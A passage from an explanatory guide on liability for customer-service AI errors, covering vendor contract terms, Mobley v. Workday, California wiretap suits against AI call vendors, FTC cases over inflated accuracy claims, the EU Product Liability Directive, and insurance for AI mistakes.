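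Other useful terms are less of a burden on the vendor. They include notice before the vendor changes the model, the right to go back to the previous version, access to logs, and vendor responsibility for the suppliers it has chosen. National Law Review recommends versions of all of these, along with a pilot before the business commits. Its advice is for buyers, so a vendor's lawyer would reject much of it.

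The retailer can estimate how much a higher liability cap is worth. If it thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a $200,000 error for which the vendor would be liable, raising the cap from $60,000 to $200,000 would save it $7,000 a year on average. It should be willing to pay somewhat more than that if a $140,000 loss could put it out of business. The 5% is a guess, and a company would need to measure its chatbot's errors to make a much better estimate.

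## When does the cost fall on the vendor or an insurer?

A liability cap limits what the retailer can claim from its vendor, but it doesn't bind customers or regulators, who never signed the contract. In the United States, customers and regulators have pursued vendors over discrimination, secret recording and false advertising. In the EU, new rules let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker. These legal routes don't help much when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong return period. Insurance may cover some of that loss, though insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

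### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He says they all rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law did not cover a software vendor in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes Mobley relied on define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, not an AI agent. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

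Under her test, a vendor is an agent only if its software takes part in the decision. If an employer sorted applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivered the rejections would be an agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software itself recommended some people and rejected others. Lin saw no reason to treat this differently from an outside recruiter reading CVs by hand.

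She also worried about leaving nobody responsible. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that secretly built its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. Unless the vendor counted as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software disproportionately harmed Black, older and disabled applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

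More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that might include millions of applicants. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

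Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications end in one or the other. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did relatively worse where the features were on.

### Could a customer make the same argument?

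Mobley's argument depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes. Negligent misrepresentation law has no equivalent, so a customer who received a wrong answer could not simply use the same argument. Under ordinary agency law, an agent can be liable for its own wrongful acts, but the customer with the coffee machine would still have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care and had been careless.

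Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends Lin's reasoning and proposes a test that could be useful outside hiring, which is to ask which party holds the power to decide. He contrasts *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won. In that case, a journalist got false statements from ChatGPT and recognised within about an hour and a half that they were false. Chang argues that OpenAI won because the journalist had chosen the question and judged the answer, so nobody had delegated a decision to OpenAI. This is his own reading of a defamation case, and it would not fit a customer who had no reason to doubt what she was told.

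Under Chang's test, a chatbot that explains a retailer's returns policy to customers is closer to the spreadsheet, because the retailer decided the policy. An AI agent that refuses refunds using the vendor's fraud score is closer to Workday's software. If its refusals fell mainly on one ethnic group, a customer would have a good argument that the vendor had taken part in the decision, but she would still need a statute that prohibits that kind of discrimination and applies to vendors.

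Consumer credit is probably where the argument is most likely to spread. American rules against credit discrimination count a business as a creditor if it regularly participates in credit decisions. They might therefore cover a vendor whose software decides which of a retailer's customers can pay in instalments, even if the vendor is not classed as an agent.

Chang would hold some vendors liable even when an employee makes the final decision. He argues that if recruiters almost never override the software's recommendations, the vendor is in effect making the decisions. On this view, a business that approves an AI's output without really reviewing it increases its vendor's legal risk, which gives the vendor a reason to want genuine review. Vendors may find it easier to require review in the contract than to check whether it happens.

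California's employment regulations of October 2025 go some way towards Chang's position by defining an agent to include anyone who performs one of an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated system. Chang treats the agreement between Lin, California's regulator and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence for the theory. But their opinions are hardly independent, because the regulator finished its text after Lin had ruled and the lawyers were arguing for their client.

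A vendor that loses a lawsuit may still not bear the cost. Chang expects indemnity clauses to redistribute it. In response to the objection that liability would cripple software companies, he notes that Workday already negotiates such clauses. With a clause as broad as Intercom's, a vendor could try to recover the cost from the retailer.

### Privacy suits over recorded conversations

Vendors face a more immediate risk from the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law that plaintiffs now use against companies whose AI listens to customer calls. Section 631 prohibits a third party from secretly reading or listening to a communication in transit. A business cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, so these cases usually depend on whether the vendor is a third party or an extension of the business, like a tape recorder.

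The leading case is *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs called companies such as Verizon and Home Depot, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. They say they didn't know that Google was listening to and transcribing the calls. Google replied that it only supplied a tool.

FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* describes two tests that courts have used in such disputes. Under the extension test, the vendor counts as a third party only if it used the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it counts as one if it could have done so. Lin, who is also the judge in this case, applied the capability test to Google in February 2025. She found it plausible that Google could use call data for its own purposes, whether or not it ever had, because its terms allowed this if its business customers gave permission.

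The reasoning for the capability test is based partly on the statute's text. Another clause of section 631 expressly prohibits using intercepted information, so a court that required use under every clause would be adding a condition the legislature left out. The objection is that a broad reading of the test could treat nearly every cloud telephone service as an eavesdropper, because almost any company that processes a call on its own servers could technically keep the data.

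Other decisions have gone both ways.

| Case | What the vendor's software allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Took phone orders for Domino's | Claim survived in 2025 |
| *Gutierrez v. Converse* | Handled chats on a shoe company's website | Converse won in July 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Recorded and analysed support calls | Claim survived in November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcribed calls to dental clinics | Federal claim dismissed in January 2026 |
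| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Answered calls to a Chipotle restaurant | Filed in July 2026 |

*Taylor* is the case closest to a customer service chatbot, because the AI itself spoke with the caller. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the caller thought she was talking to a Domino's employee when she gave her order and payment details. The court adopted the capability test and pointed to her allegation that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own services.

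*Lisota* had a different outcome because the plaintiff sued only under the federal Wiretap Act. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that the Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. The court applied the exemption because it decided that listening and transcribing were essential to an AI telephone service. Farley and Saladrigas expect more plaintiffs to rely on state laws like California's instead.

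Plaintiffs may also find it easier to start a case with the capability test than to win one. *Gutierrez* had reached the stage where a plaintiff needs evidence, and the federal appeals court for California found no proof that the vendor had read or tried to read any messages (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*). A month later the same court dismissed *Popa v. Microsoft*, a website-tracking case, because the plaintiff had shown no concrete harm. Aiello (2025) suggests in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that this decision could end capability claims in federal court, though judges might still treat a telephone call as more private than a visit to a website.

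Plaintiffs have adapted their approach. In *Thompson*, the caller sued in a California state court, where the rules on harm can be less strict, and used SoundHound's own privacy policy against it. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) says she quoted the policy's statements that SoundHound uses conversations to improve its services and shares some data with partners. A recording had told her that the call would be recorded, but she argues that it did not disclose that an outside AI company would use the call.

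Google now makes the opposite argument about notice in *Ambriz*. Google says its business customers told callers that outside service providers would record and help with the calls, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). It filed its latest brief in September 2026, asking the court to dismiss the third amended complaint.

These cases matter because California allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of injury, as InfoLawGroup's *One Claim Down* notes. If a court counted 1,000 secretly recorded calls from the retailer's customers as 1,000 violations, the total would be $5 million, more than eighty times the $60,000 a year the retailer pays. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that the governor has since signed a bill restricting one type of privacy suit. But the bill concerns website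 tracking and, as ZwillGen's *SB 690 Passes California Legislature* points out, leaves section 631 unchanged.

The retailer could be sued too, as Heartland Dental and Converse were. Farley and Saladrigas warn that plaintiffs' lawyers treat a vendor's published customer list as a list of future defendants. Turning off training on the retailer's calls may not be enough under the capability test if the vendor could turn it back on. The retailer would be safer with a contract that forbids any use of the calls except to serve the retailer, and a notice that tells callers an outside company's AI is listening.

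None of these suits depends on whether the AI's answers were right. A vendor could be liable for recording a conversation without the customer's consent even if the chatbot's answers were accurate. With that consent, the vendor would not be liable under wiretapping law, even if the chatbot misled the customer.

### Vendors that oversell their AI

Regulators can act against a vendor for making deceptive claims to its business customers. Under American law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers, including small businesses, about something that affects their decision.

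In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software it said could replace human sales and customer service representatives. The FTC alleges that the company deceived entrepreneurs and small businesses about their likely earnings and its refund guarantees, and that some of them lost as much as $250,000. The case therefore concerns the sale of a business opportunity as much as the software's conversational ability.

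Two smaller cases relate more closely to wrong answers. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate in tests on general text. Workado agreed in 2025 to stop making such claims without evidence. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI produced fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs. He thought this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

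A chatbot vendor that advertises 99.9% accuracy takes a similar risk. Its contract may disclaim any guarantee about the output, but a regulator can still challenge the advertisement.

This may still not get the retailer's money back. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC can't obtain refunds under its main court power and usually has to prove that the company also broke a specific rule. It alleged that Air AI broke its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, but an ordinary exaggeration about accuracy might not break either. The retailer could bring its own claim that the vendor's sales pitch misled it into signing, so it should keep a copy of the pitch. However, many contracts try to prevent the buyer from relying on anything outside the written agreement.

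### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

For some kinds of harm, a European customer will not need to prove that the vendor was careless. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Article 4 expressly includes software, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Member states must adopt national rules by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

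An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if the company withholds that evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use a contract or a disclaimer to limit its liability to the injured person.

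The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customer who paid to post back her coffee machine has no claim under it, and Moffatt would have none either.

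Suppose instead that the machine starts to spark, and the chatbot tells her to clean it while it is plugged in. If she is injured, she might claim against the vendor as the maker of the chatbot and against the model developer as the maker of a defective component. The retailer could be at risk too, because under the directive a business that presents itself as a product's manufacturer by putting its name on the product counts as one.

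The vendor's best defence might be that bad advice is not a defective product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that a reader had no product liability claim over a printed Austrian newspaper after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A court could treat a chatbot's advice the same way, or it could find that the software that generated the advice was itself unsafe. The second view seems better for a chatbot sold to answer customers' questions, since that is the product's function, but no court has had to apply the new directive to one.

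In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped more customers. It would have made it easier in some cases to prove that a careless company's AI had caused a loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National contract, consumer and negligence law therefore still governs claims over a false refund promise.

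### Which existing insurance might pay?

A business usually holds several liability policies, and companies wrote most of their standard terms before chatbots could improvise.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Would it cover a wrong return period? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some claims over advertising or defamation | Usually not |
| Professional or technology errors | Customers' financial losses from mistakes in a service | Possibly, especially if the vendor made the mistake |
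| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks | Usually not, if nobody attacked the system |
| Media liability | Defamation and copyright claims over published material | Usually not |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Not the customers' claims |

The vendor's policy for technology errors is the most natural fit, since it exists to cover faulty software. But it pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract caps that at $60,000, a $5 million policy does not entitle the retailer to more. The retailer can cite the vendor's insurance when negotiating the cap, because an insured vendor may accept one closer to its policy limit.

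The retailer's own insurance won't cover most wrong answers individually, because they cost less than the deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays). Air Canada probably would not have made an insurance claim over C$812. In the earlier example, a search fault cost the retailer $50 for each of 4,000 customers. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing if each complaint counted separately, but $190,000 if they all counted as one event. The retailer should check how its policy groups related claims before it considers the overall limit.

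Insurers may also contest claims over newer technology. Law360's *Insurer Refuses To Cover Software Co. In Wiretap Suits* describes a software company whose customers' web activity led to privacy suits. One of its insurers told a court it owed nothing under a $5 million policy, while the company argued that its first layer of insurance was used up and the refusal was improper. Vendors that record calls could easily face a similar dispute, though this one is not about AI.

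### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, many insurance policies did not mention AI. This "silent" cover let businesses argue that an AI's mistake was covered like any other. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, weakened that argument by issuing optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, and a narrower one removes only cover for advertising claims.

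The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional, directors' and similar policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, including promises made by a chatbot. Under that exclusion, the retailer would probably have no cover for the sixty-day answer, even if an employee had approved it, because the claim would still arise from the use of AI.

Insurers are understandably cautious because insurance works best when losses are largely independent. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas a careless employee creates losses at only one company. Still, an exclusion for every use of AI is too broad, since it treats a spelling tool much like an AI agent with access to the company's bank account. These exclusions are optional, so a business may be able to negotiate a narrower one, but only if it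 notices the new clause when it renews.

### Policies written for AI errors

Other insurers see the gap as a chance to sell new cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs badly. The insurer first assesses how well the system works, and the policy pays out if performance falls well below that level. For example, a fall from 95% correct answers to 85% could trigger a payout.

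This trigger is better suited to errors caused by a vendor's faulty update than to those caused by an old Christmas article. If a chatbot answers 5% of 60,000 questions wrongly in a normal year, those 3,000 errors are part of its expected performance, and the policy may not pay for them. A retailer that wants cover for an ordinary false statement needs a policy triggered by the customer's claim itself, whatever the chatbot's average accuracy.

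Munich Re has sold a related product since 2018. A vendor promises its customers that its AI will reach a measurable standard, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes if it doesn't. This could make the accuracy warranty from the previous section more realistic, because a small vendor could make a substantial promise without risking its survival. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents and has advertised cover of up to $50 million.

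High limits don't show how readily these insurers pay. There is little public record of claims under AI policies, so a buyer can't judge an insurer by its claims history as it could with fire insurance. For now, the wording of the policy's trigger matters more. The retailer should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would cover the sixty-day answer if the old article caused it, and whether coverage would change if the vendor's search caused it.

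### How an insurer can require human oversight

Insurers can require oversight measures that the law does not. They may ask applicants who can shut the chatbot down, how often employees review its conversations and which payments need approval. They may then make some of those measures a condition of cover.

A careless answer on the insurance form can leave a company without coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an American manufacturer's cyber policy after an attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use an extra login check throughout its systems but used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to cancel the policy. A retailer that tells its insurer "an employee approves every refund above $100" should therefore make sure this is still true at Christmas, when the queue is longest.

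In Britain, an insurer generally can't refuse to pay because a business ignored a safeguard if doing so could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. So skipping the refund approvals would not affect a claim over a false statement about a jug. Other countries' laws can be stricter on the business.

Insurers could improve oversight because, unlike most regulators, they lose money when it fails. But a policy that only requires a person to approve each answer would achieve little. An insurer would learn more by asking how many deliberately planted errors employees catch. It could charge less to a retailer whose employees catch 80% of them than to one that has never run such a test.

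### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent it, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Customer-facing AI is a good test of this idea because the same wrong answer can have very different causes.

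Suppose a new version of the model begins to misread dates. The retailer could find the fault by testing, but every other shop would have to run the same test. If testing costs each of the vendor's 300 customers $500, they spend $150,000 to find one problem. If the vendor could test once for $20,000, it should pay for the errors that such a test would have caught. The model developer may be the only company able to repair the model, but it doesn't know which shops depend on dates. The vendor is better placed to notice the fault and can go back to the previous version until it is repaired.

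Responsibility for a faulty setting depends on who chose it and how clearly they were warned. Suppose the chatbot is set to answer from its general knowledge when it finds no article. If the vendor made this the default, the vendor should bear the loss, because it can protect all 300 shops by changing the setting once. If a retailer turned the setting on despite a clear warning, the retailer should bear it. A warning on page forty of a manual would not make the retailer better placed than the vendor to prevent the loss, because 300 people would have to find and understand it.

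In what looks like the easiest case, the old Christmas article, the retailer should pay, because its editor could have deleted the article in a few minutes, while the vendor would have had to follow the returns policies of 300 shops. But the vendor could have built a field for an expiry date, which would make this mistake less common everywhere. A vendor that left out such an obvious and inexpensive feature has a weaker claim to be blameless.

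Expecting customers to check an answer against the returns page is unfair, and it takes more time in total than correcting the answer at its source. If 4,000 customers each spend three minutes checking, they spend 200 hours on an error that one editor could have fixed in a morning. Air Canada made much the same argument against Moffatt, that the customer could have checked.

A more serious weakness of the principle is that finding out who could have prevented the error most cheaply may cost more than the error itself, and the customer can't wait for the answer.

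The retailer should therefore compensate the customer first, and then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor could have prevented the error more cheaply. The Product Liability Directive works similarly for injuries, since the injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it.
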